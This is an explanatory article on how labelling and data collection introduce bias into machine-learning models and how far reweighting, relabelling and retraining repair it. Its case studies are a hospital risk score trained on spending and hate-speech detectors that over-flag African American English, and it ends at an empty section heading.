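# Bias from labels and data collection in AI training sets, and how far retraining repairs it

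## How labels and data collection put bias into a model

Bias in machine learning is a systematic lean in a model's output, such as making more mistakes about one group of people than another or favouring one side of a political dispute. Much of it comes from the training data, the examples used to build the model. People choose which examples to include and which answer, or label, to attach to each one. A model trained on those choices reproduces their patterns, including the unfair ones. The usual remedy is to change the data and retrain the model, but how well that works depends a good deal on how the bias arose.

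### Examples, labels and models

A training example is one recorded case, such as a photograph or a job application. Its label is the answer that goes with it, such as "cat" for the photograph or "hired" for the application. The model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. According to *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), TDWI's explainer for people who work with data, the program takes an input, computes a prediction, compares it with the correct answer and adjusts itself according to the difference. After enough rounds the predictions improve, and developers can use the model on cases that have no label.

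Developers use the term "ground truth" for the "correct answers" in that loop. These are the labels they treat as correct, whether or not they are, both in training and when they test the model on examples they held back. If a manager turned down good candidates for bad reasons, the ground truth for those candidates is still "rejected", and nothing in the loop distinguishes these wrong labels from right ones.

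*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, adds photographs of women until the sexes are equal in number, and sees the errors on women fall. The other has a model that rates job candidates and seldom recommends women. This engineer also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes. More data helped the smile detector because its training set had too few women. The hiring model had been trained on human ratings that were biased against women, and the new examples came with ratings that had the same bias.

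### How the bias gets in

Developers often cannot record the thing they care about, so they record something related instead, called a proxy label. For example, a diagnosis is a proxy for having a condition. It is a poor proxy for women when self-reported pain is a symptom, because doctors are more likely to misdiagnose women in such cases or miss the condition altogether (Suresh and Guttag). A model trained on the diagnoses will underestimate illness in women. Random errors in a proxy matter much less, since they average out given enough data. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines label bias as a gap between the proxy and the real thing that differs from group to group. Loosely, the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, or wrong in a different direction.

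Where no record exists, developers pay people to supply the labels, and these annotators do not all judge alike. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine a survey of hospital patients that includes the question "Is the patient anxious?" Each interviewer covers one region, and the one in Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. A model trained on the pooled answers will predict more anxiety for patients from Eindhoven, even though they are no more anxious than patients elsewhere.

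Selection bias concerns who is in the data. About 45% of the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image recognisers, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a model trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. This problem would remain even if every label were correct. Having too many examples of one kind causes the same problem. Google's guide for developers gives the example of a surveyor who tries to predict sales by questioning the first 200 customers to answer an email. That sample probably contains too many enthusiasts.

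Records of past decisions carry the prejudices of the people who made them. In the 1970s a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical-journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that the programmer studied how the admissions staff chose applicants and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and of applicants from ethnic minorities. The program reproduced the panel's prejudice without adding to it. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely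 because of their sex or racial origin. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988).

Accurate data can also produce unwelcome results, and these are harder to deal with because there is no wrong label to correct. Women made up 5% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts. Suresh and Guttag leave it to the people affected to judge what such a search should return, and they note that Google chose to show more women.

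Finally, someone can slant the data on purpose. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this experimentally in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using American census records to train a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They switched the label of 20% of the high-earning women in the training data to "low" but left the test data unchanged. With the original labels, the model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men by 8 percentage points. With the altered labels, the gap was 21 points.

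In the same experiment, Ceccon and colleagues also tested missing data. When they kept the labels and removed 80% of the women from the training data, the gap rose from 8 points to 9. It reached 21 only when they removed every woman. Across eight such comparisons on seven datasets, removing the disadvantaged group entirely increased the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two, while flipping all of its positive labels did so in six. This is decent evidence that wrong labels tend to do more damage than missing people. However, six of the eight comparisons used simple models on tabular data, so the result may not hold for photographs of faces.

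### Counting the errors

Judging whether a model is biased, or whether a repair worked, requires counting its mistakes for each group. Suppose a tax office uses a model to flag returns for inspection. The counts below are invented.

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty return, flagged | 180 | 12 |
| Faulty return, missed | 20 | 8 |
| Sound return, flagged | 120 | 28 |
| Sound return, passed | 680 | 52 |
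| All returns | 1,000 | 100 |

A flag is a "positive" prediction here, and a faulty return is a true positive case. Most of the measures in use come straight from these counts:

- Selection rate: the share of all returns that the model flags. It is 300 of 1,000, or 30%, in the majority group and 40 of 100, or 40%, in the minority group.
- False positive rate: of the sound returns, the share that the model flags. 120 of 800 (15%) against 28 of 80 (35%).
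- False negative rate: of the faulty returns, the share that the model misses. 20 of 200 (10%) against 8 of 20 (40%).
- False discovery rate: of the flagged returns, the share that are sound. 120 of 300 (40%) against 28 of 40 (70%).
- Accuracy: the share of all predictions that are right. 86% against 64%. The lowest figure for any group, here 64%, is the worst-group accuracy.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both use the number of honest people in the minority group whom the model flags, which is 28 here. The false positive rate divides that number by all the honest people in the group, while the false discovery rate divides it by everyone flagged in the group. Which error harms people depends on what the model is used for. In a tax check, a false positive leads to a needless inspection, whereas in hiring, a false negative means a good candidate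 doesn't get the job. Evening out one measure between groups can also widen the gap in another.

Accuracy across both groups is 84%, close to the majority's figure, because the majority supplies ten of every eleven returns. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) showed the same effect in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a dataset by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, with most waterbirds over water. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard model scored 97.3% on average on new pictures but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had relied on the background as a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in the world. The model had fitted the training images almost perfectly, including the rare ones, so the failure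 appeared only on new pictures.

With only 100 returns in the minority group, chance alone could put the 64% anywhere from about 55% to 73%. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that the common practice of comparing a gap with a fixed threshold often flags gaps that are only noise in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size.

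### Retraining, reweighting and relabelling

Retraining means fitting the model again on changed data, either from scratch or from its current state. Fitting it again on the same data would produce much the same model, so any reduction in bias depends on how the data are changed.

Deleting the column that records the group, the fix most people think of first, can fail to reduce the gap between groups. Kamiran and Calders tried it on American census data, where the model again predicted high incomes. The model's selection rate was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women with the sex column, and 16.7 points higher without it. Other columns still gave clues to a person's sex, including one that recorded whether the person was a husband or a wife. On Dutch census data, deleting the column roughly halved a gap of 35 points, which still left a large gap.

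Reweighting keeps every label and makes some examples count more in training and others less. An example with a weight of 2 counts as if it appeared twice. The standard formula comes from Kamiran and Calders, and AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, implements it:

w(group, label) = P(group) · P(label) / P(group, label)

P stands for a share of the training data. The top of the fraction is the share of examples that would have this group and this label if group and label were independent, and the bottom is the share that actually do. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1. After weighting, the positives in any group add up to P(group) · P(positive), and the whole group adds up to P(group). The positive rate in every group is therefore P(positive), the rate in the data as a whole.

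Suppose groups A and B have 500 people each, and 250 in each group truly deserve a positive label. A biased process turns 100 of B's positives into negatives. In the records, A now has a positive rate of 50% and B has a rate of 30%, and the overall rate is 40%.

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 250 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8 | 200 |
| A, negative | 250 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.25 = 1.2 | 300 |
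| B, positive | 150 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.15 = 1.33 | 200 |
| B, negative | 350 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.35 = 0.86 | 300 |

Both weighted rates are 40%. They are equal, and they are both wrong, since the true rate is 50%. The formula takes the overall rate in the records as given, and the 100 lost positives had already dragged that down. Group A, whose labels were right all along, now has too few positives. The 100 wronged people in B are still in the data as negatives, with a weight of 0.86 each, so training still pushes the model to reject people like them, if a little less hard. (Other weights can recover the true labels, under strict assumptions about how the errors arose.)

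Relabelling changes the labels themselves. Finding the 100 people and restoring their positive labels would correct the data, but that takes evidence from outside the records, which is usually unavailable. Kamiran and Calders offer an automatic method, which they call "massaging". It changes some of B's negatives to positives and an equal number of A's positives to negatives, choosing borderline cases with a model trained on the same records. Their formula for the number of swaps is the gap in rates times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total: 0.2 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 50. Both rates again come to 40%, but all 50 changes in A are new errors. Even if every change in B corrected a wrong label, 50 old errors would remain alongside the 50 new ones, leaving as many wrong labels as before.

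Reweighting works much better when the labels are sound and only the group sizes are unbalanced. On the waterbird images, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% after retraining with more weight on images that a detection method had flagged as likely to show a bird against an unusual background. Accuracy on the common combinations of bird and background fell by one or two points. The result comes from a single run on one dataset, so the exact size of the gain is somewhat uncertain.

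### When the test labels carry the same bias

Developers normally test a model on examples held back from the same collection, which were labeled by the same process. A model that reproduced the records for groups A and B exactly would therefore score 100% accuracy on such a test, with false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups. Measured against the truth, it would miss 100 of the 250 deserving people in B, a false negative rate of 40%, and nobody in A.

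A second model that picks out all 500 deserving people and no one else would score only 90% against the records. It would accept 100 of the 350 people in B whom the records list as negatives, all of them wrongly listed, so its measured false positive rate would be 29% in B and zero in A. An auditor who had only the records would approve the first model and send the second back for favouring B.

The selection rate avoids this problem because it does not depend on the labels. The first model selects 50% of A and 30% of B. But the rate cannot show whether the groups differ in qualifications. A defender of the model could reply that B has fewer qualified people, and the records would support that claim. The program at St George's had passed a test of this kind, but its high correlation with the panel measured how faithfully it copied the panel.

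Kamiran and Calders faced this problem in their experiments, where they changed only the training data and always tested on unaltered labels. In one run on the American census data, they used a resampling method, which duplicates and drops examples instead of weighting them. This cut the gap in selection rates from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. They concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they saw no neutral alternative, since any other test would require assumptions about which labels are wrong. If the labels were biased hiring decisions, testing against them would not show whether a drop of that size came from the model making new mistakes or no longer copying old ones.

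Mhasawade and colleagues propose a test that uses a second label. This label must depend on the quantity of interest and, once that quantity is known, have no further connection with group. If the second label differs between groups among people with the same model score, the model is also unfair with respect to the quantity of interest. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy second label can hide a real one.

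## A hospital risk score trained on spending instead of illness

Many American hospitals run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses, in which nurses coordinate treatment and patients get extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to help choose who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The model behind the score predicted what a patient would cost, and hospitals used this as a proxy for how much care the patient would need.

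Health systems and insurers apply commercial tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. Outside researchers can rarely check them, because the companies keep the models and data private. Obermeyer's team had the score's inputs and outputs, knew which label the maker had used, and could link each patient to medical records and test results. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), they found the bias by accident while studying the effects of the programmes, when routine statistical checks showed surprisingly low scores for Black patients.

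### Why spending looked like a good label

The model uses a year of each patient's insurance claims, which include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified automatically for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary care doctor some background information and asked whether the patient would benefit.

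Spending is an attractive label because insurers already record it, whereas health has no single agreed measure. It also tends to rise with illness, since sicker people need more care and, on average, get more. The programmes exist partly to save money, so it seems sensible to look for savings among the most expensive patients. The rest of the industry had made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

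Spending can stand in for illness only if equally ill people cost about the same whatever their race. In this hospital, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Differences in which conditions patients had explained part of that gap, but $1,144 of it remained after adjusting for them. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

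Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for two kinds of explanation. One is poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children. The other is patients' relationship with the health system, including discrimination, doctors' misjudgements of Black patients' pain, and distrust that some researchers trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. These causes cannot be separated using the hospital's data, but the effect on the model is the same whichever of them lowered the spending.

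### Equal scores, unequal health

The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score meant the same thing for both groups, a property called calibration:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, Y is some outcome in the following year, and E is the average. The equation holds if Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome, and it can hold for one outcome but not another.

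The model predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score failed when health was the outcome. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier clinical studies that these two differences correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

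Given the spending gap, any accurate cost model would have produced this result, so predicting cost better would not have helped. Suppose, for illustration, that a White patient with three chronic conditions costs $8,000 a year. A Black patient with three conditions would then cost about $6,200, and would have to be sicker to reach $8,000 and get the same score.

A developer who tested the model against spending would therefore have passed it. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either, because the score seemed to favour Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. That difference was too small to reflect the difference in illness, since Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for White patients.

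### Where the 46.5% comes from

To measure the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They compared the White patient just above the 97th percentile with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Since the number of places stayed the same, the selection rate rose to roughly 11.7% for Black patients and fell to 1.8% for White patients.

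The 46.5% came from swaps based on the conditions patients turned out to have in the year the score was meant to predict, not from a trained model, which would have to forecast those conditions. It is best read as an estimate of how many places were going to the wrong people, not as the result a hospital would get by retraining.

### Retraining on other labels

None of the spending figures was wrong, so there were no individual labels to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues instead changed what the label recorded. They trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same training method, and none had race as an input. The only difference was the label:

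- Total cost: everything spent on the patient in the year, as in the original score.
- Avoidable cost: spending on emergency visits and hospital stays only.
- Active chronic conditions: the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

The table shows who ranked in the top 3% under each model and what share of the year's spending and illness that group accounted for.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
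|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The group also included fewer of the most expensive patients, and its share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. How much that matters depends on the programme's purpose. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it raises some other costs, such as primary care and help at home. The group selected by the conditions model accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, meaning emergency and hospital spending, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost very little by switching.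 One that cared only about avoidable costs would have done best with a model trained to predict them, which also raised the Black share by half.

After finishing this analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the score's maker, which Nature named as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Optum repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. The researchers and Optum then worked together to reduce the bias. They kept the same patients, training process and inputs, which still excluded race, but replaced the spending label with an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. By their measure, this reduced bias by 84%.

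### What the 84% measures

The measure is the total number of extra active chronic conditions that Black patients have compared with White patients who have the same risk score. At the 97th percentile in the hospital's data, for instance, ten Black patients would have about 48 conditions and ten White patients about 38, an excess of 10. Across Optum's national data, the excess was 48,772 conditions under the original score and 7,758 under the retrained one, a reduction of 84%.

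The figure measures how sick people are at a given score. It does not show how many more Black patients got a place in a programme, or whether anyone's health improved. It comes from a test on stored data, and a hospital would benefit only if the company put the new model into its product and the hospital used it.

The test also favoured the retrained model. The new label included health and the test counted chronic conditions, so the model was partly tested on what it had learned to predict. A test on blood pressure or blood sugar would have been more independent. Even so, there is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. Changing only the label in training reduced bias on both the hospital's data and Optum's.

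### Whether doctors made up for the score

Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It told Nature that the cost model was only one of many elements hospitals were meant to use in choosing patients, "including, most importantly, the doctor's expertise".

This is a fair description of how the programme worked. Doctors considered everyone above the 55th percentile, and their responses largely determined who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues could therefore check whether the doctors had corrected the bias. About 1.3% of the sample enrolled, and 19.2% of those people were Black. The researchers compared this with several simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

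| How patients get a place | Black share |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted number of chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost, ignoring the original score | 17.2% |
| Highest predicted number of chronic conditions, ignoring the original score | 29.2% |

If doctors had picked out the sicker patients at each score, actual enrolment should have been close to 26.9%. Instead, it was less than one percentage point above the result of a random draw, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Doctors' expertise did little to offset the score at this hospital. However, they may have had less freedom than the comparison implies, because the simulations leave out some practical limits on enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attended.

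Optum could have made the stronger argument that doctors choosing patients without a score might do worse, though the study did not make that comparison. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that his team's unpublished analyses in public health, criminal justice and education had found machine-learning systems to be biased, but less so than people. That would be a reason to keep using a score, but not to keep this label when a better one was available from the same records.

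### Diagnoses are proxies too

A more serious objection is that the new label includes a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and people who have trouble getting care may never be diagnosed. At this hospital, Black patients were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94, and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Doctors tend to find high blood pressure or early diabetes at regular appointments, so it is plausible that more of the Black patients' illness went unrecorded.

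If so, the count of conditions is biased in the same direction as spending, though probably less. The original finding would still hold, because the true gap in health at equal scores would be wider than the one reported. But the repair would probably have reduced bias by less than 84%, because undiagnosed conditions are missing from both the 48,772 and the 7,758, and a model trained partly on diagnoses can't learn about them directly.

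The laboratory results provide a partial check, because a blood test can show uncontrolled diabetes even if no one has diagnosed it. Like the condition counts, they showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. But someone has to order the test, so these results also miss people who stay away from doctors.

Mhasawade and colleagues describe the problem with causal diagrams, which draw arrows from causes to their effects. Illness has arrows to both spending and diagnosis. They require that a proxy for illness be linked to race only through illness. Spending fails this requirement because barriers to care also link it to race. Diagnosis meets it only if equally ill Black and White patients are equally likely to be diagnosed.

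Mhasawade and colleagues also showed that correcting a model against the wrong label can widen a gap in illness. They trained a model to predict spending without using race, on synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the hospital's data without exposing real patients. Among patients at the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients later cost more than Black patients. A developer might see that as an error that favours Black patients and add race as an input to fix it. When the researchers did this, spending at that percentile became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions grew wider. This was probably because the model could now learn that Black patients cost less than White patients with similar claims, and so gave them lower scores.

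That re-analysis, like the original study, treats the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy. Mhasawade and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true outcome. In one, both available proxies were biased, and a model trained on the true outcome was fair by that outcome but looked unfair when tested against either proxy. An auditor who had just those two proxies could have rejected the only fair model. The researchers' method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and they leave open how to spot a biased one without it.

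A label that measures health instead of money can also be flawed. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that estimates how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live. The model's estimates may therefore reflect those conditions as well as the benefit of the scan, and rank Black patients lower as a result.

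A care management programme should ideally choose the patients it would help most. Hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and both the spending label and the conditions label depend on that assumption. But some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse, while a less sick patient with badly controlled diabetes may gain a lot. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

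The conditions label is still a better choice than spending, because it found more recorded illness and lost almost none of the avoidable costs. But the repair is harder than the 84% suggests. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning the model with another variable is easy, "But the hard part is: what is that other variable?" His team planned further unpaid work with the company on a model that would predict several measures of health together. Such a model would at least depend less on any one measure. The same difficulty arises wherever the recorded quantity depends on how institutions treat people, as when police models use arrests as a proxy for crime.

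### Whether hospitals still use cost-trained scores

The retrained model worked in tests, but it is unclear whether it ever replaced the original. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, published as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, Obermeyer said that the company had responded positively and that he had worked unpaid with its technical staff to rebuild the model. He said it was "not totally clear" whether the company had since been selling the rebuilt version or the original.

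Obermeyer was more pessimistic about the wider industry. He believed that cost-predicting scores were still in use and had seen no evidence that anyone had withdrawn them. None of the companies involved had publicly disavowed them. The committee's chairman, Senator Ron Wyden, suggested that 100 million patients might still be subject to biased scores and then attributed that number to Obermeyer. Obermeyer had estimated 150 million for 2019, but he gave no current figure in his reply to Wyden. His testimony is good evidence that the problem had not visibly gone away, though it is one expert's belief and not a survey of products in use.

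At the same hearing, Obermeyer asked that developers state exactly what their models predict, so that nobody can sell a cost forecast as a measure of "risk" or "need". He also asked that independent parties test the models on new data, with separate results for legally protected groups. If hospitals had known in 2019 that they were buying a cost forecast, some might have questioned using it to judge who needed care.

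Obermeyer returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF about how far the industry has come since the study. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) argues that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unfairness, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. He offers hospital leaders a checklist to use before buying a tool and sample contract clauses requiring openness from vendors. He adds that research on racial bias in health care AI is deepest for Black patients and has gaps for other groups. Similarly, another witness at the 2024 hearing said that almost no studies had looked at disability in the models in current use.

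## Hate-speech detectors trained on annotators' judgements

Social media companies and news sites get more comments than moderators can read, so they use software to find the abusive ones. The software gives each comment a toxicity score, and the site hides or reviews those that score high. There are no existing records of toxicity to train the software on, so annotators label a sample of comments. In 2019 two research teams found that models trained on labels like these were much more likely to flag tweets in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, than tweets in the English typical of White Americans.

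### How a toxicity dataset is made

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied two widely used collections of tweets. To build the first, published in 2017, Thomas Davidson and others started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech. At least three annotators sorted each of nearly 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive or neither, and the majority's choice became the ground truth. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published the second in 2018, with five annotators labelling each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

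Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so searching for listed terms reduces the number of posts annotators must label to find it, but it also skews the dataset. In the Davidson data, 77% of the tweets were labelled "offensive" and only 17% "neither". A model trained on these tweets therefore has few examples of the listed words being used harmlessly.

Annotators also lack context. Those who labelled the Founta tweets saw only the text, not the author's profile or the rest of the conversation. Context matters for words whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as slurs that their former targets now use with each other as friendly terms. It also matters for ordinary dialect. Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, at 95%.

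The majority vote then discards what the minority of annotators knew. Suppose 20% of a pool of annotators recognise a tweet as a friendly greeting and the rest take it for an insult. If five of them label the tweet, those who understand it will be in the majority only about 6% of the time. The other 94% of such tweets enter the training data as toxic, and the final labels don't record any disagreement.

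### Dialect and the "offensive" label

To test whether dialect affected the labels, Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used an existing model based on 60 million tweets with locations and on census data about who lives in those places. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35). The correlation with the hate-speech label was weak, at −0.06 in the Davidson data and 0.14 in the Founta data.

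They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-back tweets. The table gives two kinds of error by dialect.

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson data: wrongly predicted "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson data: wrongly predicted "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta data: wrongly predicted "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta data: wrongly predicted "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

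Both classifiers were too harsh on tweets in African American English and too lenient on the others. Accuracy alone would not have shown this. On the Davidson data, the classifier was right about 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others, so a developer who compared only those figures would have concluded that it worked better for Black users.

The errors carried over to other tweets. On a separate collection of tweets whose dialects had been estimated, the Davidson classifier gave those in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for those in White-aligned English. On tweets from survey participants who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*,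 trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same kind of bias in all five.

Some of the words that mark a tweet as African American English are also swear words, so the annotators may have been reacting to the swearing. The survey tweets partly avoid this problem because their authors' race was not inferred from vocabulary. But they have no toxicity labels, and the comparison is valid only if Black and White authors write equally toxic tweets on average.

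The annotation experiment in the 2019 study is more convincing because the text stays the same. Sap's team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets. One set of workers saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect, and a third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each set rated every tweet. For tweets in African American English, the answers were:

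| What the annotators knew | "Could offend anyone": yes | "Offensive to you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

One line of information therefore removed about a fifth of the "could offend anyone" labels. The effect of dialect alone on answers about personal offence was too small to distinguish from chance. The drop in "could offend anyone" labels is good evidence that missing context produced some of the bias, but weaker evidence that such prompts would fix it. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can sometimes reinforce annotators' prejudices instead of reducing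 them.

### What annotators believe

Annotators with the same information still disagree. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, then asked them about their politics and beliefs. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. In a second study, closer to ordinary dataset work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post.

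Beliefs mattered most for posts hostile to Black people. The higher participants scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they rated these posts. The correlation was −0.57, so belief scores statistically account for about a third of the variation in these ratings.

For posts in African American English, the effect was reversed and far smaller. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation, and their beliefs were not significantly linked to rating the posts as offensive. The second study found somewhat clearer effects: conservative annotators rated such posts as both more offensive and more racist. Still, racist beliefs explain much more about why detectors miss abuse of Black people than about why they flag Black people's own posts.

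The researchers had also expected White annotators to find African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but the results did not show this. The first study had only about 80 Black participants, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, the result counts against the simplest remedy, which is to hire annotators by race without asking what they know about the dialect.

In a pilot test, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different groups. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that the detector had learned one group's view.

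### Adding harmless examples

The best-known early repair dealt with a different fault in the same kind of detector. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2018) describes a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The model gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

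The labels on those comments were mostly fine, but the collection had too few harmless comments that used the word, so the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. They assumed these were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. For each overused term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples into line with that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short.

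To measure the bias, they put 51 identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic, and compared the false positive rate for each term with the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(term)|

The sum is zero if the model makes this error equally often for every term. It fell from 74.13 to 52.94 after the repair. A control model trained with 4,620 extra passages chosen at random scored 77.72, so extra data alone did not help. Each of the 51 gaps can be at most 1, so totals above 51 probably cover all ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. General performance hardly changed.

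More training examples improved Suresh and Guttag's smile detector because the labels were sound. Adding tweets in African American English to a hate-speech detector's training data would help less, because annotators' labels for that dialect are biased.

### Repairs aimed at dialect

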